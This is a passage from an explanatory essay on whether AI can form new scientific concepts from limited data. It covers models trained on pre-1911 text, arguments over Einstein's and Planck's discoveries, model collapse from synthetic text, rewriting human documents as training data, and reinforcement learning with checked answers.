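Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained an even smaller model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on texts from 1800 to 1875. Its output described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", which is original but explains nothing. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, points out that the right answer for a model that stops at 1913 is a person who does calculations, and the same applies to this earlier cutoff. Grigorian and Yaghoobian also found that two humanities scholars mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian passages for machine-written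 ones, so human judges can be unreliable.

### Zahavy's argument from scarce observations

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that current language models could not invent general relativity even with enough computing power. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction, but thinks they lack the kind of abduction that produces new theories.

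Zahavy argues against the view that discovery is a form of data compression, a search for the shortest description of the observations. Such a search works when the current theory leaves large errors to explain, but Newton's theory of gravity left almost none. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Mercury travels about 540 million seconds of arc in that time, so the discrepancy was about one part in 12.5 million, and a model trained to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to reduce. An undiscovered planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, was also a simpler explanation for the anomaly than a new theory of space and time.

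Einstein started from a coincidence in Newton's theory, in which mass has two roles. A body's inertial mass, mᵢ, resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass, m_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls on it:

$$m_i a = m_g g \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g$$

Here a is the body's acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses were equal to about one part in a billion, so all bodies fall at the same rate, but nobody knew why. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. In a lift accelerating through empty space, dropped objects would all hit the floor together, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable within a small region, a claim called the equivalence principle.

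The principle leads to predictions that no one had tested. Light crossing a lift of width w takes a time w/c, where c is the speed of light. If the lift is accelerating upwards, its floor rises towards the beam by

$$\frac{1}{2}\,g\left(\frac{w}{c}\right)^2$$

Light must therefore fall in a gravitational field too. Light crossing a lift three metres wide on Earth would fall by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a third of the width of a proton. No measurements available in 1907 could have revealed this.

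Zahavy believes that Einstein reached the principle by imagining bodily sensations, which a system trained on text has never had. He proposes training AI in simulated worlds where it can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable to see what happens. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can perform ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best fits a patient's symptoms. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that no existing text describes.

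Zahavy also thinks that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity. Einstein took two years to correct the mistake, and a program that systematically left out different assumptions might have found it sooner.

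This concession is a problem for Hassabis's version of the test, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that the sun bends starlight. A complete archive up to 1911 would therefore contain the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model cannot form. Testing Zahavy's claim requires an earlier cutoff, such as Hla's.

The argument is most convincing for a model trained only on measurements. When a small network was trained on simulated orbits, for instance, fitting ellipses predicted the planets better than Newton's law did, so training did little to favor the law. But physicists' writings also contain arguments, complaints and unexplained coincidences. By 1907 a reader could have known that Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. So even when a model's prediction error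 is low, its training text may still contain contradictions. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could spot them, but not that it could find the right way to resolve them.

### Did Einstein need a body?

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply to Zahavy with the example of Max Planck, who introduced quanta in 1900. Planck was trying to explain the radiation from hot objects. Classical physics gives every possible vibration of the radiation the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no highest frequency, so the total energy is infinite. Planck assumed that a vibration of frequency ν can gain or lose energy only in units of hν, where h is a new constant. Its average energy then becomes

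$$\frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT} - 1}$$

At low frequencies, the average energy per mode is almost exactly kT. When hν is ten times kT, it is about a 2,200th of kT, so high frequencies contribute very little and the total energy is finite. Planck used Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the ways to distribute energy, without needing to imagine any physical sensation.

The example is good evidence that forming a new physical concept doesn't require a body, but it doesn't show that observations are unnecessary. Planck already had a formula that fitted the measured radiation, and he introduced quanta to explain why it worked. Balani and Panda acknowledge this formula but elsewhere write that there was no dataset to compress.

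They also summarise two other replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations without the lift, by treating gravity as the effect of a particle, the graviton, and working mostly by deduction. This route relies on quantum field theory, which physicists developed after general relativity, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could not have used it. Farmer suggests that Einstein's insight may have been an "identity abduction", the recognition that two separately developed ideas describe the same thing. If so, a model might make the same discovery from text about inertial and gravitational mass.

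Balani and Panda think that language models lack something else, a physical penalty for being wrong. They argue that because a model uses no more energy for a false answer than for a true one, nothing forces it to abandon a bad theory. They cite an experiment in which a model with 70 billion parameters got 100% of familiar physics tasks right but only 17% of unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty about the next token hardly changed. This shows that the model was badly calibrated, but not that calibration has to involve energy. Their formal result covers only models with fixed parameters. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which wrong answers have consequences because the training program changes the parameters. They haven't tested their proposal or extended it to mathematics.

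*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) splits Zahavy's jump into four steps and tests models on one of them, which is overriding the standard answer when the given facts rule it out. Several models could do this. But the test supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out which ones mattered.

Another objection, which Balani and Panda attribute to the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, is that a model may produce a good hypothesis only because its training text is full of explanations people have already worked out. This is hard to rule out for a model trained on the modern web. A vintage model with clean data could not have copied a later theory, so it tests the objection much better.

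### Choosing what to work on

Shalyt and colleagues don't think that AI lacks creativity. They point to surprising moves in the board game Go and to recent counterexamples in mathematics. To describe what they think is missing, they sort discoveries into three rough categories:

| Category | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A: new solution or prediction | Transistors | Prediction of protein folding |
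| B: new equation or law | Kepler's laws | Formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C: new principle or mathematical framework | Calculus | None |

They argue that new ideas are easy to find in a sufficiently large search space. It is harder to judge which of them are worth years of work and could lead to an experiment. Good physicists develop a feeling for this but seldom write it down, so language models have few examples to learn from. Next-token prediction also favours what most people in a field already think, and a revolutionary idea usually looks wrong at first.

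A shortage of data may limit new concepts in physics, but more text of the usual kind would probably not help much. The missing data may be records of how researchers choose problems and when they give up on them. A system might also learn to make these choices by trying out many theories and seeing which ones produce useful results. Shalyt and colleagues recommend giving AI mathematical software in which it can propose principles, derive their consequences and discard the ones that fail.

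The physicist Suvrat Raju makes a similar point in Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, saying that current models still lack the "scientific taste" to choose a question worth studying. The article also reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a possible step towards category C, a new approach to quantum gravity developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports mixed reactions to the work, which one critic called a "publicity stunt".

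### What a failure would mean

If a vintage model failed to discover relativity, the failure would provide little evidence about the effect of missing data. Nearly every physicist of 1911 failed to discover it too, and these models are weak in other ways. Talkie was trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/25,000 of the compute used for Grok 4. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would occur about 260 times in talkie's training data and 33,000 times in DeepSeek V4's, so talkie may not even have learned all the physics known in 1930.

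*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, shows the effect of this weakness. Talkie did best when the researchers scored the probability each model gave to possible answers, because its style matched the period. When models wrote their own answers, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The modern model benefits from hindsight, but it is also much more capable.

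Levine and colleagues planned to release a model on the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. In September, their website still listed it as a plan, and *Time Machine Experiments* still counted talkie among the largest vintage models. In October, Wilkowski wrote that there was still too little ready-to-use historical text for really large models.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of old text, which would still be too little to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. At the Chinchilla ratio, a trillion tokens are enough for a model with 50 billion parameters, trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training on the same text four times would be enough for a model four times larger, trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Adding text in other languages would help, especially German, in which Einstein and Planck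 published.

To check whether size is the problem, an experimenter could ask the modern twin, which was probably trained on many explanations of relativity, to apply the theory to new problems. If it couldn't, the vintage model's failure to invent the theory would not be evidence of the limits of old text. If the twin applied the theory well and the vintage model produced nothing close to it, missing data would be a more plausible explanation, though using a theory is much easier than inventing one.

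Shalyt and colleagues suggest another test that avoids the shortage of old text, in which AI systems try to discover the hidden laws of artificial worlds. Researchers can use the most capable models, because no existing text describes the laws of a newly invented world. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a simple version, though their designers built them from familiar ideas. If AI systems learned to find deep theories in such worlds but still produced none about the real one, Shalyt and colleagues think the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or impossible to test.

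## Training on text written by other models

A developer short of human text can have a model generate additional text. Such synthetic data is cheap and practically unlimited, but models trained on nothing else get worse from one generation to the next, and rare concepts disappear first. Keeping the human text in the training data prevents most of the damage. In several recent experiments, models also learned more from a small amount of human text when another model rewrote it than when they trained on the same text again.

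### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained a new model on that output alone. The new model wrote the training text for the next one, and so on for nine generations. Perplexity on the real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and perplexity rose only slightly.

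Later generations of models produced more and more text that the first model rated as highly probable. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never produce, because each generation learned the mistakes of the one before. The setup probably exaggerated the loss of variety, because the software compared several continuations for each passage and favoured the most probable. This removes unusual wording even if the model has learned it.

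Shumailov and colleagues list three causes of collapse: a finite sample of text, a model too simple to represent the text exactly, and imperfect training. The first alone is enough to cause collapse, as a very simple model shows.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose the model is just a bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from a curve with variance σ², fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The usual fit sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. After t generations the expected variance is

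$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)^{t}\sigma^2$$

which leaves 37% after 100 generations. Most runs lose more than that. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects the bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of its starting value, because a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99%. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with this correction. Bigger samples delay the collapse. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the spread vanishes after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each.

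Narrowing a bell curve makes extreme values rarer by a much larger factor than moderate ones. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the centre stays in place, the share of values more than one original standard deviation from the centre drops from 32% to 10%. The share more than three away drops from one in 370 to one in 1.4 million.

### Why rare concepts go first

Concepts in text behave similarly. Suppose each generation of models trains only on text from the previous one, the datasets are all the same size, and each model mentions every concept as often, on average, as its training text did. A concept mentioned once in the original dataset then has a 37% chance of being absent from the next, and once it is absent, no later model can learn it. The chance that a concept has been lost completely is as follows.

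| Mentions in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Below 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 14% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

A concept with ten times as many mentions lasts about ten times as long, which agrees with the rate that *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* derives for words. Common concepts therefore last a very long time.

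Real models would lose rare concepts sooner than in this table. They recall rare facts less reliably than common ones, so they would write about the rare ones too seldom. A model also needs several examples to learn most concepts, so a concept becomes unlearnable before its last mention disappears. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays an argument that, for the same reason, this loss may affect languages with little text online earlier and more severely.

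Average loss would reveal little of this, because rare concepts affect so few tokens.

### Adding to the old text instead of replacing it

In these examples, only the first model trains on the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when later models train on it too. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

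The larger dataset doesn't explain the difference. In a control experiment, the researchers grew the dataset just as fast but filled it only with the latest model's stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a limit for linear regression. Say that fitting the original data once produces a squared error of 1. If each generation replaces the data, it passes on all the errors before it and adds 1 more, which makes 100 after 100 generations. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only one part in i of the total at generation i, and the squared error it contributes shrinks to 1/i². The total can never exceed

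$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

With the growing but entirely synthetic dataset, the total would be about 5.2 after 100 generations and would keep rising without limit.

The experiments provide weaker evidence that accumulation preserves rare details. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so the stories contained little unusual material to lose. In a similar test with photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear.

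Later work mostly confirms that human text has to stay in the training mixture. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that many studies have found bounded errors when developers keep some human data. Bounded errors can still grow, however, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating too much synthetic data gives a worse final model than training on the real data alone. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reviews work finding that the safe amount of synthetic data depends partly on how accurate the first model was.

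*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats collapse as a random walk and examines how the amount of data in each generation affects it. For example, if the bell curve's sample doubled every generation, starting from 100, its expected variance would never fall below about 98% of the original.

Developers can easily avoid replacing all human-written training text with model output by keeping copies of the web from before chatbots were common. Those copies cover every concept that people had written about by then, but not newer concepts, which appear only in text collected after machine writing had spread across the web.

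### Having a model rewrite human text

Developers usually give a model a human document and ask for a new version, such as a cleaner article, a list of questions and answers, or a tutorial. They rarely ask it to write from scratch. Four recent studies measured how much rewriting documents this way helps.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025) trained over 1,000 models at Meta and Virginia Tech on web pages, rewritten pages and machine-written textbooks. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026), mostly at the AI company Hugging Face, compared ways of rewriting text. At Stanford, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, 2026) returned to their earlier problem of learning as much as possible from 200 million tokens. At Carnegie Mellon, Yu and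 Xiong (*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, 2026) gave models a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends.

| Study | Models trained | Best method | Gain | Where gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 3 billion parameters | About 30% rewritten text | Same loss 5 to 10 times sooner than with web text alone | Rewriting models above 8 billion parameters |
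| Niklaus and colleagues | Mostly 1.2 billion | 60% to 80% rewritten text | Average test score of 16.8 instead of 13.8 | Rewriting models above 1 billion parameters |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 32 rewrites or explanations per document | Worth 1.48 to 1.80 times as much human text | About 32 simple rewrites |
| Yu and Xiong | 400 million to 2 billion | Rewrites checked against the source | Worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition | Three rounds of rewriting |

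The two largest studies, by Kang and colleagues and by Niklaus and colleagues, found that rewritten text worked better mixed with human text than by itself. They disagree about the best mixture, perhaps because Kang's team measured loss on ordinary text and Niklaus's team measured performance on test questions. Neither study compared training on rewritten text with repeating the original text. Kang's team used unfiltered web pages as its baseline, so part of the gain it found probably came from tidying up bad writing.

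The kind of synthetic text made a large difference. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, at least over a single generation. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from keywords gave a notably higher loss, especially with small datasets. For smaller models and datasets, the best training mix often contained less than 5% textbook text.

Stanford's study has the cleanest comparison between rewriting documents and repeating them. Its baseline, a 300-million-parameter model trained with the best number of epochs and weight decay, reached a loss of 3.55. Mixing in 32 rewrites of each document lowered the loss to 3.41, and more rewrites would probably have added little. Kim and colleagues then joined all the rewrites of a document into one long text that ended with the original, which raised the data saving from a factor of 1.48 to 1.64. The best method, which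 split each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how each piece leads to the next, raised it to 1.80. If training datasets grew 2.4 times a year, as they did until 2025, that saving would offset about eight months of growth.

Yu and Xiong report larger gains on nine tests of knowledge and common sense. With 4 billion tokens of human text, their largest model averaged 54.5% when the text was simply repeated and 58.6% when it was rewritten. A model trained on 70 billion tokens of fresh text averaged 57.8%. But rewriting had turned many documents into questions and answers, which resemble the tests. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday passage continues, the model trained on fresh text scored higher, at 56% compared with 54%. Niklaus and colleagues saw the same pattern, with large gains in reading comprehension and small losses in common sense.

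A more capable rewriting model didn't reliably produce better training text. In one comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter model scored 15.3, and those trained on text from a 27-billion-parameter version scored 14.8. Variety seems to matter more than neatness. When asked for mathematics problems, Qwen 3 followed the requested format every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of cases, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Of 1,000 problems from Qwen 3, 115 began with the same words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

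Rewriting can also increase the supply of usable human text. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote web pages with the lowest ratings for educational value as tutorials, then replaced half of a highly rated dataset with these tutorials. The score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Without rewriting, the low-rated pages scored 8.8. Some of the text that filters discard may therefore be worth keeping, including the occasional page about an obscure idea.

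### The information argument

There is a simple objection to all of this. A model cannot write down information it doesn't have, so rewriting a text should never teach anyone more than the text itself. Information theory has a precise version, the data processing inequality:

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X)$$

W is some fact about the world, X is the source text and Y is the rewritten text. I(W;X) is the number of bits the source reveals about the fact. Suppose the source says a new compound boils at a whole number of degrees between 100 and 115. There are 16 possibilities, so four bits are missing. A rewrite that states 108 degrees as fact has a one in 16 chance of being right, and further rewriting won't improve those odds.

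The inequality applies to the rewriting model's training data as well as to the text it rewrites. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million in their experiment. Its rewrites could have included information from that training data. This would help a small model, but it would help a developer much less if its best model had already been trained on all the available text.

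Kim and colleagues give three reasons to think that knowledge from Llama doesn't fully explain the gains. First, a student model five times larger gained even more from the synthetic text, although it had less to learn from the teacher. Second, in earlier work, Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rewrites, without a stronger teacher. Third, simple alterations such as blurring a picture help image models at almost every scale, and rewriting may help language models similarly.

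### What computation can add

The inequality also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. To such a reader, the number 8,633 and the statement "8,633 = 89 × 97" contain the same information. Anyone else has to compute the factors, which is impractical for very large numbers.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of information for readers with limited computing power. They look for the program P that gives the shortest total description of the data X,

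$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

among programs that run within a fixed time. The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. They call the first term epiplexity. It measures how much structure a reader with that much computing power can learn from the data, while the second term measures what still looks random. Unlike ordinary information, epiplexity can increase when a computer transforms the data.

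One experiment used rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps. One rule produced a regular pattern, which the models learned quickly. Another produced a pattern so disordered that they learned nothing. With a third, rule 54, the models kept improving as they trained, because it creates shapes that travel and collide in partly predictable ways. Equally short programs that take the same time to run can therefore produce rich training data, trivial data or noise.

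The order of the same data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final position. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and training on that order gave a higher loss. It also gave higher epiplexity and a model that was much better at judging which side was ahead. Kim and colleagues suggest that their joined documents worked best with the original at the end for a similar reason. Recovering a detailed original from rough rewrites is harder than summarising it, and the model may learn more from it.

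In another experiment, a model learned a method that the program generating its data never used. The program generated sequences of eight symbols by looking up probabilities in a table, then hid part of the table. To predict the sequences well, the model had to estimate the hidden probabilities from the symbols it had already seen, which it learned to do. A model's concepts can therefore go beyond those used to produce its training data.

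Epiplexity has limits as an answer to the shortage of text. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, since the structure may be irrelevant. For a fixed dataset of D tokens, they also derive a maximum that grows only as

$$D^{1-b}$$

where b is the exponent for data in the scaling law. With the original Chinchilla value of 0.28, ten times as much text contains about five times as much learnable structure. More computing power applied to the same text eventually runs into this ceiling, while data from a new computation counts as a new dataset.

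### What an outside check can add

Checking synthetic text against something outside the model can add information even in the ordinary sense. If a model writes 16 versions of the sentence about the compound, one for each temperature, and a chemist measures the boiling point and deletes the wrong ones, the remaining sentence contains the four missing bits. In general, a check that accepts a fraction p of equally plausible drafts adds up to

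$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits for each draft it accepts. The information comes from the measurement, and the model only supplies the candidates. A calculator or proof checker adds no facts about the world, but it does the computation that separates a correct result from a plausible mistake. Another language model trained on the same text can catch contradictions but has no way to know whether the answer is 108 or 109.

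Yu and Xiong's check is weaker than a measurement, but it shows how much selection matters. They used reinforcement learning to train their rewriting model, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source and covering what the student hadn't yet learned. Among documents converted to other formats, the share faithful to the source rose from 35% to 96%. Without the reward for faithfulness, the gain over repetition fell from 5.2 times to 2.1 times.

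This kind of check also blocks new ideas. If a rewriting model correctly stated a general law from a single page that gave only two examples of it, the model would lose the reward because the page did not support the law. The method helps a student learn what is already in the text, so its success is little evidence either way on whether synthetic text can supply new abstractions.

### Can synthetic text carry an abstraction the source lacked?

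Text written by a model can teach another model an abstraction missing from the original training data, if a model or a search forms the abstraction first. For example, one network learned to use rotation to add on a clock with 113 hours, although none of the roughly 3,800 sums it trained on mentioned rotation. If the network could write, it could explain the rule in one sentence, and a student model could learn from that sentence instead of from thousands of sums. The sentence would state a concept that appears nowhere in the sums, although a reader with unlimited computing power could work it out from them.

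Synthetic text can also supply missing combinations of ideas. A developer can ask a model to connect two ideas that no human document discusses together. This could provide the kind of variety that helped image models recognise unseen combinations. But if a concept has only ten human examples, a hundred new explanations written by a model will all depend on those ten, and will misrepresent the concept if the examples do.

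The four rewriting studies measured loss on ordinary text or scores on standard questions, so none of them tested for new abstractions. A direct test would remove every statement of some general rule from a dataset, train a rewriting model only on what remained, and see whether a student model trained on its output could apply the rule to new cases. Kim and colleagues considered training their own rewriting model from scratch, but a capable one would have cost too much.

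## Reinforcement learning and the mathematics results of 2026

A model can also make training data by attempting problems. If a program can check the answers, the checks add information that doesn't have to come from human text, and compute is the main limit on the number of attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The mathematics results of 2026 are directly relevant to whether models can form new abstractions, because at least one of the proofs contains a construction that an expert on the problem had never seen.

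### AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero showed in 2017 that a program can learn to play at a superhuman level without human examples. It started with the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, and a network with random parameters. The network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search program used both to look ahead about 800 times before each move. After a game, training adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had preferred and to predict the winner. Looking ahead finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network could learn from games that were better than it could play unaided.

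*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

Some of what AlphaZero learned seems to have been new to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the network for concepts that did not appear to be in human games and picked chess positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters solved more of these positions after studying AlphaZero's moves, though four players are a small sample and practice alone may explain the improvement. AlphaZero learned without human games, so any such concept must have come from playing against itself.

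Board games are an easy case for reinforcement learning. Even random moves eventually produce a winner in Go, so AlphaZero had results to learn from right away. Because a program that writes random symbols will practically never prove a theorem, language models start from human text. Reinforcement learning becomes useful once they solve some problems by themselves.

### Rewards for correct answers

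*Agentic Large Language Models* describes reinforcement learning for language models as a single loop of data generation and training. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal logic, factual questions and games as subjects suited to this method. The checking program might compare a final number with the known answer, run code on test cases or verify a formal proof.

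In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each answer gets a score that depends on how the rest of its group did:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of } r}{\text{standard deviation of } r}$$

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result.

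If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per try gets at least one correct answer in only 8% of groups of eight. With a one-in-a-million chance, it would need about 125,000 groups on average to get one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies exploration as the main difficulty because correct answers may be rare.

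The supply of such data is large, but each attempt adds little information from outside. A right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit, however long the answer, while a single token of ordinary text contains about 2.6 bits at a loss of 1.8 nats per token. Reinforcement learning can replace human text only with a lot of compute and a stock of problems at the right level of difficulty.

### Pass@k and the case against new abilities

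Yue and colleagues questioned whether this training adds any abilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, then

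$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With a 1% chance per try, the model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries, because 0.99²⁵⁶ is about 0.08.

The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when the number of tries, k, was large. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one try. After training, it has a 60% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the others.

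| Tries per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

Training has made this model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned a fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the base models and could not exceed their limits. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, added new patterns of reasoning.

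This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning cannot replace missing text, but pass@k has weaknesses as a measure of ability. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time.

For long answers, the measure cannot separate old abilities from new ones. A language model gives every token some probability, so a base model could in principle write any proof. If it gave each token of a 2,000-token proof a 90% chance, it would produce the whole proof about once in 10⁹¹ tries. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero's random starting network could already play every winning game, since it could choose any legal move.

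### Longer training and new combinations

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 updates on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many tries it had. The gains were largest where the original was weak. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already good, pass@k hardly rose or even fell. These results fit the view that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task and the length of training.

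In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled what a model knew beforehand by inventing functions that change strings of letters. For example, f might reverse a word and g might double each letter, so that g(f(cat)) is "ttaacc". They first taught the model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. The model learned to solve new pairs and longer chains than any in its training. Training it to predict the tokens of correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The skill of combining functions carried over to another task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

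*OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on single mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably extend to problems that combined them. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots, and it mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied combined practice to ordinary mathematics problems, using the answer to one as an input to the next. For example, a model might add the numbers from 1 to 4 and then count the diagonals of a polygon with that many sides. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three problems after practising on pairs, compared with 40% after practising on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

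Even then, some combinations remain harder than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve problems with more numbers than in training and with structures absent from training. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before deeply nested ones, and kept having trouble with nesting on the right, as in 2 + 3 × (5 + 7). A model that writes from left to right may have to write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

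The dispute was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue's team, that training on problems in a planned order can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

But the two sides disagree less than they appear to, because making existing skills more reliable can let a model prove things that were practically out of its reach. Suppose a proof needs six steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole proof about once in a million tries, so 256 tries will almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will find the proof 53% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce new combinations of existing skills without any new human text. These experiments provide much less evidence that it can produce a concept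 that isn't a combination.

### The mathematics release of October 2026

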